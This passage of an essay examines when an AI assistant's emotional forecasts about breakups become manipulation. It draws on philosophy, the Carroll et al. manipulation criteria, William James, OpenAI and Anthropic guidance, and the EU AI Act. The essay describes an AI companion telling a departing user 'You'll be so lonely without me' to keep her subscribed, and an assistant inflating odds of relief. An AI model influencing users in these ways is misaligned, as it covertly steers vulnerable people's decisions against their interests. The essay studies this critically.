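| Bad relationship | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Good relationship, after an argument | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Both women stay because each expects leaving to bring a benefit of 3 and a distress of 4. If an assistant correctly tells them that the distress will be only 2, both leave. This is the right decision for the first woman. But correcting only one of two errors can make a decision worse, as it does for the second woman, who also overestimates how good life without her boyfriend would be. Her exaggerated fear had been cancelling out that error.

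An assistant may find it hard to tell these women apart. It hears only one side, often just after an argument, when the benefit of leaving is likely to look largest. Knowing that most people recover doesn't help it either, since people also recover from leaving good relationships. For the same reason, feeling fine three months later doesn't show that a woman was right to leave.

Among Eastwick's students, a correction would have changed expectations most for those who were most in love, although many of them may have had good reason to stay. Most of them were probably far from leaving, so the correction might not have changed what they did. The people whose decisions it could change are those already close to leaving, and their fear is probably less exaggerated.

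Some fears about leaving a partner aren't about future feelings. A woman may fear that her partner will become violent or that she won't be able to pay the rent, and an accurate forecast of her distress wouldn't make either less likely.

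## When does an emotional forecast become manipulation, and what should an assistant say?

Influence alone doesn't make an emotional forecast manipulative. A doctor who gives a patient an accurate and hopeful prognosis may lift her mood, and few people would call that manipulation. The main accounts of manipulation agree that such a forecast isn't manipulative and that OkCupid's false match scores were. They disagree about careless forecasts and open emotional pressure. They also don't settle what an assistant should say when any of several forecasts would come true if the assistant gave it. The assistant can often avoid choosing by describing what tends to follow each option, but that also influences people, as does refusing to answer.

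### Four forecasts

Suppose the assistant tells the woman that people usually feel less regret than they expect. The few studies of regret support this, and the reply also reassures her, so she ends up with less regret than she would have had. Now suppose it estimates her chance of relief at 60% but tells her 90%, to give her the courage to leave. EmotiCal's designers did something milder when they enlarged small predicted mood boosts. OkCupid told pairs with a true score of 30% that they were a 90% match, to test whether the number itself affected them. Finally, suppose a user of a companion app, which offers an AI character as a friend or partner, says she is about to delete it. The character replies, "You'll be so lonely without me."

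The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing another person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes this definition. The secrecy matters because people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it.

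Robert Noggle, another philosopher, argues that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as a fear out of proportion to the danger. What counts as faulty depends on the manipulator's own standards, so someone who sincerely passes on a mistake isn't manipulating anyone.

Carroll and colleagues study AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They identify four things to look for, but don't settle on one definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as working out how its behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require a humanlike mind. Covertness is how unaware people are of the attempt to change them. The paper cites a definition of harm under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it.

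| Case | Is it hidden influence? | Does it aim at faulty mental states? | Carroll and colleagues' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | No, since nobody intends the influence | No | Possibly some covertness, but no intent |
| Exaggerated forecast | Yes | Yes, unless the exaggeration makes itself true | Intent and covertness, with uncertain harm |
| False match score | Yes | Yes | Covertness and probably little harm; the intent was the company's |
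| "You'll be so lonely without me" | Only if the purpose is hidden | Yes, if it exaggerates | Strong incentive and possible harm; intent would need testing |

The companion's plea is a problem for the first account because the user knows that the character is trying to make her stay. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a 2023 paper on how the law should define manipulation, accepts covertness as a good rough measure but warns that relying on it can backfire. One solution is to consider whether the purpose is hidden, as well as whether the attempt is. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see. The character talks about the user's loneliness but doesn't mention the company's interest in keeping her as a subscriber.

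The app's plea might also be accurate. Someone who talks to the app every night may well be lonely for a while after deleting it. A friend could tell her so without manipulating her, but would probably add that it will pass, or suggest someone to call. If the app adds neither, its forecast could be correct and still frighten her more than the facts justify.

Researchers could test whether the companion app has intent by checking whether its behaviour depends on the effect it has. Carroll and colleagues describe work that treats a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Researchers could train a copy of the app with simulated users who leave faster when told they will be lonely. If the copy stopped making that forecast and found another way to keep them, the original forecast was probably a means of keeping users. If the copy kept predicting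 loneliness, the app may only have been imitating dialogue from its training data. Other tests of intent require knowing a system's goals and its model of the world, which are both hard to determine for a language model.

### Carelessness and encouragement

An assistant could also say "you'll feel relieved within weeks" because people gave such replies a thumbs-up in training, without anyone intending to mislead the user. Under the hidden-influence account, this wouldn't be manipulation. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina follows the philosopher Michael Klenk in rejecting the idea that manipulation requires intent. In this view, a person is manipulated if an injustice gives her beliefs or emotions she wouldn't otherwise have had, and a lack of care can be enough. Farina's example is someone who spreads misinformation without caring whether it is true.

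By that standard, a developer who never checked whether the assistant's confident forecasts were accurate could be responsible for manipulation. The standard seems to suit chat assistants better than a search for hidden plans, since overconfidence is probably more common than plotting. But this broader definition makes manipulation hard to distinguish from ordinary bad advice.

The exaggerated forecast is difficult for a different reason. Suppose each point of exaggeration raises the woman's chance of relief by half a point. Announcing 90% instead of 60% then raises the real chance to 75%, so she is still overconfident by 15 points. If each point raised the chance by a full point, it would reach 90%, and her belief about the outcome would be correct. Her only mistake would be thinking that the assistant had estimated 90% from her story, when it had estimated 60%. She would then probably trust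 its judgement too much the next time she asked.

She might still be better off. Some philosophers accept that manipulation can be beneficial. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation, where registrations increase greatly when people have to opt out instead of opting in. They add that even a beneficial manipulation may do harm by overriding someone's own reasoning.

Openness can sometimes remove the problem. In another of Farina's examples, a woman has told a friend that running regularly would be good for her and that she dislikes running alone. One morning the friend texts to invite her for a run. The friend influences her, but she knows why. Likewise, a user can ask for encouragement, and OpenAI lists a "tailored pep talk" before a difficult conversation with a boss as a good use of ChatGPT. "You can do this" won't deceive someone who has asked for a pep talk, but "You have a 90%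 chance of getting the raise" might, because it sounds like an estimate.

### When several forecasts would come true

An honest assistant wouldn't tell a couple they had a 90% chance of separating if it expected 75%. But in the earlier mathematical examples, a couple could have a 30% chance of separating if they heard 30%, and a 90% chance if they heard 90%. Either forecast would be honest, so the assistant can't choose between them by following a rule against exaggerating.

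The same problem could affect the woman's decision. Suppose her chance of regretting the breakup would be 20% if the assistant told her 20% and 70% if it told her 70%, while her chance of regretting staying would be 40% whatever it said. She would then be less likely to regret leaving than staying if she heard 20%, but more likely to if she heard 70%. The assistant would therefore influence which decision was right as well as which one she made. If she heard 70% and stayed, she would never learn that hearing 20% would have made leaving the better choice.

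These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that breakups work this way. Expectations would need to affect regret much more strongly than the experiments on strangers and sleep can show. But the possibility is a reason not to assume that an assistant can always choose what to say based on accuracy alone.

### William James on trust

The philosopher and psychologist William James discussed a similar problem in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought people may sometimes let their hopes decide, but only if the evidence can't settle the question, both options are believable to the person, something important is at stake, and they can't avoid choosing.

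One of James's examples is whether another person likes you. If you assume they do and treat them with trust, they may come to like you, but if you stay distant until you have proof, they probably won't. James concludes that "faith in a fact can help create the fact". Curtis and Miller's experiment, described earlier, later produced this effect between students who had just met.

The argument seems to favour an assistant giving the hopeful forecast. If "you two can make this work" and "you two won't last" would each come true once believed, a couple who want to stay together have good reason to believe the first. Clifford's rule, to believe only on sufficient evidence, doesn't help them choose, because the evidence depends on what they believe.

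A common objection is that trust doesn't require belief. A woman can be kind to her boyfriend and plan a holiday with him while unsure whether they will last. The experiment that separated what people wanted from what they expected partly supports this, because people behaved warmly when they wanted a stranger to like them. If acting in hope is enough, an assistant that has reason to think trying is worthwhile can tell her so without saying that things will work out.

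Another objection is that people can't simply choose what to believe. Someone who doubts that her boyfriend loves her can't remove the doubt by noticing that certainty would help. An assistant might remove it with a confident forecast, but then the assistant has made the choice that James wanted to leave to her. He defended people's right to take a risk with their own beliefs, which is different from a right to take that risk for someone else without telling them.

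The argument can also keep people in bad relationships. A woman whose partner keeps hurting her may believe that he will change if she trusts him enough. James's conditions aren't met here, because there is evidence about whether he will change. But she may find this hard to see, and an assistant that has heard only her hopeful account may miss it too.

### How could an assistant choose?

James's argument suggests choosing the forecast that best serves what the user wants. This works fairly well once she has made up her mind. If she has already left and both forecasts would come true, the assistant has little reason to give the one that makes her miserable. But before she decides, the rule lets the assistant strongly influence her decision. In the example above, her chance of regret is lowest if the assistant announces 20%, and she then leaves. She may also care about a promise, her boyfriend's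 happiness or their shared home, and she may be asking because she hasn't yet worked out how much each of these matters.

If the assistant instead chooses the forecast that influences her least, it may tell her something false. In the earlier distress example, only a forecast of 6 had no effect, but it repeated the woman's own mistake and was two points too high. The only correct forecast was 2, which lowered her distress by two points.

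The rule works better if the assistant considers only forecasts that would be correct once given. Suppose a couple would have a 21% chance of separating if they heard no forecast. Hearing 30% would raise that chance by 9 points and hearing 90% would raise it by 69, so the rule favours 30%. If their chance without a forecast were 85%, the rule would favour 90%, even though a forecast of 30% would also be correct and might be what they both want.

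A third rule is to tell users that the forecast affects the outcome. The assistant could tell the couple that their chance of separating depends partly on what they expect, and is about 30% if they expect to last and about 90% if they don't. Because this answer gives a forecast for each expectation, it stays true whichever they come to believe. It also leaves more of the decision to the couple than the other two rules do.

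But nobody has measured that relationship for real couples, so an assistant could usually give only a vague version. The couple may also be unable to choose what they expect, and if they do separate, one of them may feel guilty for not believing enough. Disclosure may not weaken the influence either. In the warning-label trial described earlier, labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how it affected them.

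Disclosure still helps an assistant test its own motives. The honest forecast about regret would keep its effect if the assistant added "and hearing this may reassure you". The exaggerated one would lose its effect if the assistant added "I actually think it's 60%", and the companion's plea would sound quite different if the character mentioned the subscription.

Telling people afterwards protects them less than telling them beforehand. Rudder notes that OkCupid gave users the correct match percentages after the experiment. One commenter on the post saw only honest curiosity in it, while another hoped he hadn't lost a relationship because of it. By then, neither could go back and write to someone whose score had been too low.

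### Replies to "Will I regret leaving him?"

An assistant has at least five kinds of reply available, and each has a cost.

| Reply | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "I can't answer that for you." | Leaves her with her own guess, which is probably too gloomy |
| Give base rates | "People usually feel less regret than they expect." | May not apply to her, and favours leaving if it covers only leaving |
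| Give conditional forecasts | "If you leave, the first weeks will probably be hard. If you stay and nothing changes, the arguments will probably continue." | Requires knowledge about causes that the assistant mostly lacks |
| State uncertainty and influence | "I don't know, and a prediction from me could affect how you feel." | May not reduce the influence |
| Ask questions | "What would you miss about him?" | Directs her attention without making a claim she can check |

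If the assistant declines to give a forecast, her exaggerated fear of leaving stays in place. As with the two women in the previous section's example, that fear may keep one user in a bad relationship and another in a good one. Declining is therefore no more neutral than forecasting, since both help some users and harm others.

A refusal can also give away an answer. Suppose good and bad forecasts are equally likely, and the assistant declines 80% of the time when its forecast would be bad but only 20% of the time when it would be good. A user who knows this and gets a refusal should put the chance of bad news at

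(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

An assistant that declines would need to do so regardless of what it would otherwise have predicted.

Base rates have the best evidence behind them, but they are easy to present unfairly. If people generally overestimate regret, they may also overestimate how much they would regret staying. Telling her only that leaving will probably feel better than she fears therefore favors leaving. The assistant should also say where a figure comes from, for example that the ten-week average recovery is based on 26 students.

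Conditional forecasts fit her question better, since she is deciding between two actions. But "if you stay and nothing changes" may describe something unlikely if her boyfriend has just agreed to see a counsellor. An assistant will make leaving look better if it always compares it with an unchanged relationship, and worse if it compares it with one in which he does everything she asks.

Questions can steer her just as much. "What would you miss about him?" points her toward staying and "What would you do with a free weekend?" toward leaving, though neither contains a false statement. Asking both would be fairer. More questions may also prolong a doubt that someone keeps returning to, as the forum member with relationship-focused obsessive-compulsive disorder complained.

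No trial seems to have compared these replies. Until one does, the best choice is probably a short combination of them, such as: "People often feel less regret than they expect, whichever way they decide. I've heard only your side, so I can't give you odds, and I'd rather not put an expectation in your head. What would need to change for you to want to stay, and what would make you sure you wanted to go?" If she has described violence or threats, her safety should come before any discussion of regret.

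The assistant should also make it easy for her to reject what it says about her feelings. *Mental AI* calls its version of this principle affective sovereignty. People should be able to refuse, delay, override or contest a system's inference about them, but outside evidence can still be used to challenge their own view. An assistant could follow this by asking whether she wants a forecast before giving one. If she later writes that she is relieved but describes crying every night, it could mention both without telling her which one shows how she really feels.

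### What OpenAI and Anthropic say

OpenAI's 2025 statement describes ChatGPT's role in personal challenges as "guiding—not deciding" and recommends weighing pros and cons for breakup questions. But many pros and cons are themselves forecasts, such as "you'd have more time for your friends" or "you might be lonely at first".

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026),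 in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. An assistant that followed these rules wouldn't promise someone relief just because they seemed to hope for it.

The new Spec also covers predicted regret, with the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't act as though she has already made the decision it predicts. The same passage warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants.

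The Spec allows an emotional forecast as something for the user to consider. The angry email is an easy case, though, because waiting an hour does little harm and few people regret it. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, criticizes many of the new examples for having answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. Someone considering a breakup might regret either choice, and a model that mentions only one of those regrets is steering the decision. Constantin reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a user who insists on a direct prediction may be able to get one. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

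Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on a rule about particular questions. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what users are asking for, the goal behind it, their wellbeing and their right to make decisions about their own lives. The woman is asking for a prediction, but she presumably wants to make a decision she can live with. The guidance treats manipulation and flattery as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, which counts against both inventing reassurance and lecturing her on why she shouldn't have asked.

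Anthropic's honesty standard for Claude rules out white lies, including a forecast exaggerated out of kindness. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, approves of such strict codes while accepting that many good people tell white lies more freely. The standard allows what Anthropic calls performative assertions, such as playing devil's advocate, because both sides know that Claude isn't giving its own view. A user could therefore ask for the most hopeful case for her relationship and get it.

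The guidance is clearest about the companion's plea. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and people should rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection. When someone depends on it for emotional support, it should show that it cares about the person having other support. Predicting that they will be lonely without it would do the opposite. OpenAI similarly says that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. By that measure, a woman who returns every day to ask whether her boyfriend loves her would count as a success, although she may be getting worse.

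Both companies say less about people in the boyfriend's position. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the interests of people it isn't working for, but its examples are people who take part in the conversation, such as the other side in a negotiation. The boyfriend isn't part of the conversation, but a forecast could still help end his relationship.

### What European law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million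 or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An honest forecast doesn't meet the first condition because it uses no manipulative or deceptive technique. The exaggerated forecast might count as deceptive, but a regulator would have to show that it caused the breakup and that the breakup was a significant harm. A false match score probably wouldn't meet the harm condition, since it usually leads to a dull conversation at worst. The companion's plea comes closest to meeting the conditions, particularly if the app repeats it to already isolated people and some of them come to serious harm.

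A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It could protect a child using a companion app, but it doesn't list loneliness by itself as a vulnerability.

The word "purposefully" could make the first ban hard to apply to an assistant that learned to influence users from their ratings. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the law was final, argued that a system can have intent without human-like reasoning if its behaviour systematically brings about an outcome. This would separate manipulation from an occasional accident. The final text partly follows this approach by covering techniques that distort people's behaviour as well as those intended to do so. A recital, which helps courts interpret the law, adds that the company need not have intended the harm.

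The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only some emotional forecasts, because they apply only to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heart rate. The Act bans such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classes them as high-risk and requires whoever uses them to inform the people concerned. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for this category until December 2027 at the latest.

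These rules don't cover an assistant that predicts relief from the woman's typed messages, because typed words aren't biometric data. They could apply if she asked the same question aloud and the assistant based its prediction on the tremor in her voice. It is less clear whether they cover a wearable that uses her heart rate to predict how she will feel tomorrow, since the definition refers to inferring emotions and doesn't mention future ones.
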